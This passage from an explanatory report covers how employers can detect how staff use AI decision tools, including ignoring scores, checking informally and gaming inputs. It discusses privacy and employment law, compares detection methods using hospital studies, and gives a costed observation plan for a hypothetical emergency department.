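Spending caps create the opposite incentive, because someone close to the limit may move work to a private account, where the employer's log no longer records it. Other employers still set minimums. According to Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), the Washington Post reported in November 2026 that some required a specific number of tokens or a certain amount of time on AI platforms.

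### What an employer may collect and keep

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any log or observation note that someone could link to an operator, even if a code replaces the name. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting it. Consent is usually a weak one, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Several other rules affect how an employer can study its operators:

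- The employer has to specify the purpose beforehand. It can't freely use a log that it collected to find software faults to rate staff. The rules are more generous towards reuse for research, provided there are safeguards.
- It may collect only what the purpose requires. Recording every screen all day would be hard to justify if a log of opened scores would answer the question.
- It may keep identifiable data only for as long as the purpose requires.
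- It has to tell operators what it collects, and they can generally ask for a copy of their own data.
- It must assess the risks in advance if monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

Recordings also contain information about patients, families or customers, who have rights of their own.

National law can give employees a say in workplace monitoring. In Germany, an employer with a works council, which is elected by staff, needs the council's agreement before introducing technology to monitor behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to technology that is merely capable of such monitoring, so it can cover an AI tool that counts each person's queries. Cornelißen calls token counters legally delicate in Germany. The agreement can also forbid managers to use the log in appraisals, which gives operators firmer protection than a manager's assurance. Rules in the United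 States are generally looser. New York State, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, but does not require a works council's agreement.

University researchers usually need approval from an ethics committee as well. The committee considers what participants know, whether they can refuse and what could happen to them if the data leaked. It may allow some deception if the study would otherwise be impossible, usually on condition that participants learn the truth afterwards. Almog told the freelancers about the research once it was over, and one withdrew their data. An employer's audit often doesn't count as research, so no committee reviews it unless the employer asks one to.

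The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system ("deployers") to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. High-risk systems include many tools for assessing creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. AI that monitors and evaluates employees is itself high-risk, so an employer that used a language model to find workarounds in chat logs and rate staff on them could take on these duties for that system too.

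None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR and national employment law apply in the meantime.

### Keeping records without breaking the promise

A log that lets a rejected loan applicant find out what went wrong may also show that the officer ran the tool five times with different debts. Deleting the log would protect the officer but deprive the applicant of that information. If the employer keeps the log, it is harder to promise operators that nothing will be used against them, because the employer can bind its own managers but not a court, a regulator or a professional licensing body.

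A workable arrangement is to keep two sets of records. The case log identifies the operator, and only people handling complaints, faults or legal claims can look up an individual. The study record contains the observers' notes and interviews without names. An outsider holds any key that links the two and destroys it on a date fixed before the study begins. Managers promise not to use the study record, or any analysis of the case log made for the study, against an operator.

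Suppose an observer sees a screener leave out an allegation to lower a score. Managers learn that this happens, but not who did it. If the family later complains, investigators can examine the case log, just as they could have without the observation. Operators therefore get a promise that taking part won't add to their risk, not complete immunity. They need to hear this and the exceptions for immediate danger before they agree.

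Once the key is gone, researchers can't go back to the log to check a surprising note, and outsiders can't verify the findings case by case. Fixing the date early also matters legally, because destroying notes when a lawsuit is likely can be unlawful. The agreement should say that destruction stops if a lawsuit becomes likely, and operators should know that a court might then order the employer to hand over the notes.

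## What each method catches and what it costs

Few employers can afford every method, so they need to know which ones find things that others miss, and what they cost. The best guide is research that applied several methods to the same work, though most of it comes from hospitals and concerns medicines, not AI.

### Several methods on the same work

Flynn and colleagues (2002) compared direct observation, reviews of patients' charts and incident reports as ways to find medication errors, and observation found the most. *Medication errors observed in 36 health care facilities* (Barker, Flynn and colleagues, 2002) defined an error as a dose administered differently from the order. That definition makes an observer's job much easier, because the observer can compare each dose with a written order. Many AI tools, including Allegheny County's risk score, have no equivalent of that order.

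Jha and colleagues (1998) found 617 adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by medicines. Chart review identified 65 percent of them, an automated search of computer records identified 45 percent, and voluntary reports identified 4 percent. Only 12 percent turned up in both the chart review and the computer search.

This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many events all three methods missed. The percentages imply that chart review found about 401 events and the computer about 278, with 74 in common, so the computer found 18 percent of the events that chart review found. If it also found 18 percent of all events, there were about 1,500, and the three methods together missed more than half. The true total is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that the two methods work independently. If each tends to find a different kind of event, they overlap less than independent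 methods would, which makes the estimate too high.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) looked specifically for workarounds at five hospitals. Nurses there were supposed to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software warned them if the two didn't match. The researchers observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed a month of override logs covering about 308,000 doses. They also used a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a group lists how each step of a process could go wrong.

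The researchers found 15 types of workaround and listed the methods that had provided evidence for each. Observation and the failure analysis each provided evidence for 13 types, meetings for 10, interviews for 6 and the logs for 3. Observation and the failure analysis together covered all 15, so the logs revealed no type that the other methods had missed. These counts don't compare the methods fairly, because the researchers didn't run them separately. For example, they used the logs to decide what to observe next.

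The failure analysis took place in a meeting room, with a team of 19 that included six nurses who used the scanners. It still identified two workarounds that observation had missed: doctors not reviewing a patient's current medicines, and nurses not checking for new orders. Like silent non-use, both are omissions, which observers can easily overlook. Only observation revealed that some nurses took the scanner into a patient's room and left the computer in the hallway, where they couldn't see its warnings.

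In the closest parallel to input gaming, nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, carts or their own belt rings and scanned those instead of the wristbands. This didn't show up in the logs, presumably because a scan of a copy looks the same as a scan of the wristband.

The reasons that nurses entered for overrides were not very informative. Nurses overrode the software for 10.3 percent of doses, and for more than three quarters of those overrides they recorded only that something would not scan. They entered reasons such as "no need to scan" for just three overrides. Perhaps nurses rarely thought that, but they may also have found it awkward to write in an official record.

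Neither Flynn's comparison nor Koppel's concerned an AI tool, so an employer shouldn't expect the same percentages. Observation may also catch less with AI, because an observer can't see someone ignore a score the way they can see someone give a pill. Records probably have the same weakness with AI, since a tool's log also depends on what staff enter and what the software was built to store. At a Belgian hospital, observers who watched nurses work and register data concluded that the electronic records would give a highly fragmented and inaccurate picture of care.

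The Dutch study *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, by Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, used observation and interviews at five healthcare organisations and found 51 workarounds. It then measured eight of these in the records of a sixth organisation, a hospital. The hospital's staff had picked the eight partly because they would be visible in the data, so the study doesn't establish how many of the 51 would show up in a log.

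One of the eight involved software that recommended a dietician for patients who scored 3 or more on a malnutrition scale. The log showed nurses arranging consultations for patients with lower scores. It could show how often they did this, but not why. The nurses explained that some patients, such as those with trouble swallowing, needed a dietician whatever their score.

The same project shows how a log can mislead analysts who don't know about a workaround. Some staff screened patients for malnutrition before admission instead of after. An analyst who counted only screenings after admission would have concluded that staff had never screened these patients.

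### Which behaviours each method can find

In the table below, "catches" means that a method can usually establish that the behaviour occurred in the cases it covers. "Hints" means that the method produces evidence that has other plausible explanations, or finds the behaviour only some of the time.

| Method | Silent non-use | Informal checks | Input gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Hints: people know their general habits but not what influenced each decision | Hints: people remember deliberate checks but forget quick ones | Misses: an honest answer could admit misconduct, though a list experiment can give a rough rate in a large workforce |
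| Interview about one recent case | Hints: reveals settled habits, but operators can't be sure that a score had no effect | Catches: going through the timeline brings conversations to mind | Hints: some operators describe it, usually in guarded terms |
| Diary | Hints: the delay is short, but the questions draw attention to the tool | Catches: operators can note a check before they forget it | Misses: few people will write it down |
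| Shadowing or observation audit | Hints: audible in a team discussion, invisible when someone works alone | Catches: the observer hears the conversation | Hints: the observer sees entries change, but operators may wait until the observer leaves |
| Screen recording | Hints: shows whether the output was open, not whether it mattered | Misses: a conversation looks like a pause | Hints: keeps every value typed, but not the true value |
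| Interaction log | Hints: identifies outputs that nobody opened, but not those that somebody opened and ignored | Misses: a phone call leaves no entry | Hints: shows repeated attempts if the software keeps every version |
| Statistical tests for altered inputs | Misses: they examine entries, not attention | Misses: checking need not change an entry | Catches: can reveal a pattern across many cases, especially with later outcomes, but rarely proves a single case |
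| Outage or randomised display | Hints: no average effect could mean non-use, or reactions that cancel out | Misses: compares only the decisions | Misses: doesn't show whether entries are true |
| Planted case | Hints: differing scores on the same case show reliance on average | Hints: a colleague or a log may reveal a check | Catches: the employer knows the correct entries, provided nobody recognises the test |

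No method reliably detects silent non-use. The closest option is to log unopened outputs and compare decisions made with and without the tool. Detecting informal checks requires somebody to watch operators or ask them. Statistical tests for input gaming are only as reliable as the records they use, and the European bank's archive was unusually complete.

### Time, money, delay, access and trust

Shadowing mostly takes staff time, and how much depends on how often operators use the tool. Lebovitz and colleagues spent a little over 500 hours on a little over 1,000 radiology cases, about half an hour per case, not counting the time to transcribe and analyse their notes. In Allegheny County, researchers spent more than five hours on observation and interviews for each recommendation they saw screeners make with the score. An employer should therefore estimate how many uses of the tool an observer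 will see in an hour before deciding to shadow anyone.

A formal audit takes longer per case. The FAA's guide for airlines estimates that observing 150 domestic flights requires at least 10 observers, each trained for two or three days and observing no more than two flights a day. If each flight takes two hours and its write-up three and a half, observing and writing take 825 hours. Training each observer for two and a half eight-hour days adds 200 hours, bringing the total to nearly seven hours per flight, not counting planning, data cleaning and analysis. Observations by colleagues during normal shifts are easier to schedule, but someone still has to do the observer's usual work.

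Recordings are easy to make, but they can also be lost easily. In Douglas County, 11 of the 52 videotaped meetings weren't properly saved. At an average of about five reports per meeting, Eiermann and colleagues lost roughly 55 reports after the teams had already put up with the camera. Someone should check each file on the day it is recorded. Transcription takes more work than recording. The 207 usable reports took about 12 minutes each, or 41 hours in total. If an hour of talk takes five hours to transcribe, that is about 200 hours of work before any analysis.

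Unlike observation, logs cost the most at the start. Suppose staff time costs $60 an hour and observing a case takes half an hour, so each case costs $30. If extracting, cleaning and understanding a log takes 200 hours, the set-up costs $12,000, as much as observing 400 cases. After that, analysing another 10,000 cases costs almost nothing.

Those 200 hours are only an illustration, and the real figure depends on the state of the records. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context*, a study of a medium-sized company, points out that smaller firms often have no written process to compare the log with, and that their data can be ambiguous. Someone has to resolve both problems before the analysis can start.

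The analysis is getting easier. *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers) describes software that guides people with little technical experience in searching for possible workarounds. *Whetting the Sword* (2024) describes a model trained to recognise workarounds at a hospital. The model's performance stabilised after 10 to 15 labelled cases, at an F1 score of about 0.75. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds. If both were 0.75, a quarter of the flagged cases would be false alarms and the model would miss a quarter of the workarounds. That is accurate enough for choosing cases to review, but not for judging an operator.

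The methods also differ in how long an employer has to wait. An airline audit takes 6 to 12 months, the radiology fieldwork took 10 months, and Grimon and Mills's randomised trial of a risk score ran for 17 months. A log may already contain the data, as it did for Beerepoot and colleagues, who had immediate access to two years of malnutrition screenings. If the software doesn't yet record the right events, though, the employer has to change it and then wait for enough cases.

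Access to a log usually requires a manager's approval, a data specialist's help and a lawful purpose. Access to people also requires their cooperation, which an employer can't simply order if it wants to see normal behaviour. The FAA advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before starting an audit, because pilots will be too sensitive to being observed. A hospital would also be wise to wait while a patient's death is being investigated.

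A method's effect on trust is the hardest to measure, because one method can damage the trust that another needs. If managers search the logs for suspicious operators in March, operators are unlikely to speak freely to an interviewer in April. The FAA warns that using a single observation for discipline could irreparably damage the credibility of an airline's whole safety programme. An employer should therefore settle the non-jeopardy terms for every method it might use before it starts the first.

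### A plan for one emergency department

In a hypothetical emergency department, 24 nurses take turns assessing about 240 arriving patients a day, with two nurses working at a time. An AI tool uses each patient's symptoms, vital signs and pain rating to recommend a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse opens a panel to see the recommendation and then sets the priority. The software logs each time a nurse opens the panel and keeps every version of an entry.

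Nurses' decisions match the tool's recommendation for 80 percent of patients, and managers want to know whether the nurses are relying on it. They have three months and 150 hours of staff time, which they could divide like this:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Agree the terms with staff and check that the log works | 12 |
| Two-hour meeting of six nurses and a facilitator | 14 |
| Eight shadowing sessions of four hours | 32 |
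| Writing up notes and discussing a few cases with each nurse | 24 |
| Comparing the observations with the log | 28 |
| One follow-up study | 40 |

Shadowing comes first, after a meeting in which the nurses go through an assessment step by step and list ways someone might bypass the tool. The meeting is a small version of Koppel's failure analysis, and it gives the observers an idea of what to look for, including omissions they might otherwise overlook.

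Spending four days on observation before turning to the log is worthwhile because it helps the analyst understand the entries. An analyst who starts with the log won't see nurses consulting each other and may not know why an entry changed. Starting with the log would still be reasonable, since this department's log is unusually good and the search for workarounds in Utrecht's hospital records took only three hours of doctors' time.

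The observers follow a different nurse in each session and see about five patients an hour, or 160 altogether. If a behaviour occurs with 1 percent of patients, independently of the nurse, they have about an 80 percent chance of seeing it at least once. What they see determines the follow-up study:

- If nurses often leave the panel closed, an outsider interviews some of them about a recent patient.
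- If nurses open the panel but rarely seem to change their minds, the software asks for a first judgement from a random sample of nurses' assessments.
- If nurses change entries after seeing the recommendation, an analyst compares the changes with patients' charts.

Suppose nurses open the panel for 144 of the 160 patients, ask a colleague about the recommendation for 12, and never change an entry after seeing it. That points to the second option. But before spending the last 40 hours, the department should find out whether the shadowing was misleading.

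To judge whether the observers saw normal work, an outside analyst checks the log for the same eight nurses on similar shifts in the month before anyone announced the study. Staff must agree to this use of the data, and managers see only the totals. If the nurses also opened the panel for about 90 percent of patients that month, and hardly ever changed an entry afterward, the observers probably saw normal work.

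A large difference between what the nurses did with and without an observer would show that the shadowing was misleading. If, without an observer, they opened the panel for only 55 percent of patients and changed an entry after seeing the recommendation for 4 percent, the observers should have seen about six changes among 160 patients. The chance of seeing none would be well under 1 percent if the cases were independent, so seeing none would almost certainly mean that the nurses behaved differently in front of the observers.

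The department should then spend the 40 hours on charts instead of first judgements. At 15 minutes each, the analyst can review 160 patients, half with a changed entry and half with the same final priority but no changed entry. As at the bank, the direction of the changes can help identify gaming. Someone gaming the tool would usually raise a pain rating just enough to move a patient from priority 3 to priority 2, without support from the rest of the chart.

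Pain can change within minutes, so a lower rating later doesn't prove that the earlier one was false. How ill the patients turned out to be is better evidence. If the patients nurses moved up to priority 2 needed urgent treatment as often as other priority 2 patients, the nurses were probably compensating for a weakness in the tool. That would still be input gaming, but the sensible response would be to fix the tool.

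If the log confirms what the observers saw, the department can ask nurses to record a first judgement, before they see the tool's answer, for 300 patients, leaving out anyone who needs immediate care. At 30 seconds each, this takes two and a half hours of nurses' time, and the rest of the 40 hours goes on changing the software and analysing the results. Suppose the first judgement matches the tool's answer for 240 patients, and nurses switch to the tool's answer for 3 of the other 60. Agreement rises only from 80 to 81 percent, so nearly all of it would have existed without the tool. Nurses switched in 5 percent of the cases where they first disagreed with the tool, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 percent.

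The log can't confirm the 12 conversations with colleagues, and an observer's presence may have encouraged them. For two weeks, the department could ask nurses at the end of each shift whether they had discussed the tool's recommendation for their last patient. With 24 nurses working ten shifts each, one minute per answer would take four hours in total, which would have to come out of the follow-up study. If nurses reported a much lower rate than the observed 7.5 percent, that would suggest either that the observers had encouraged such conversations or that nurses don't think of them as discussing the tool.

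This order wouldn't suit every department. If the nurses refuse to be shadowed, an outsider could start with interviews about randomly chosen patients from the previous day. If the software overwrites old entries, the department should fix that at least a month before announcing anything, or it will have nothing to compare the observations with.

Airlines also use their cheaper sources of data between audits. The FAA suggests that pilots' voluntary reports can show where to send observers, and that flight recorder data can show whether a change has worked before the next audit. Similarly, the emergency department could keep monitoring how often nurses open the panel and how often they change entries, and send observers back when either rate shifts or the supplier updates the tool.
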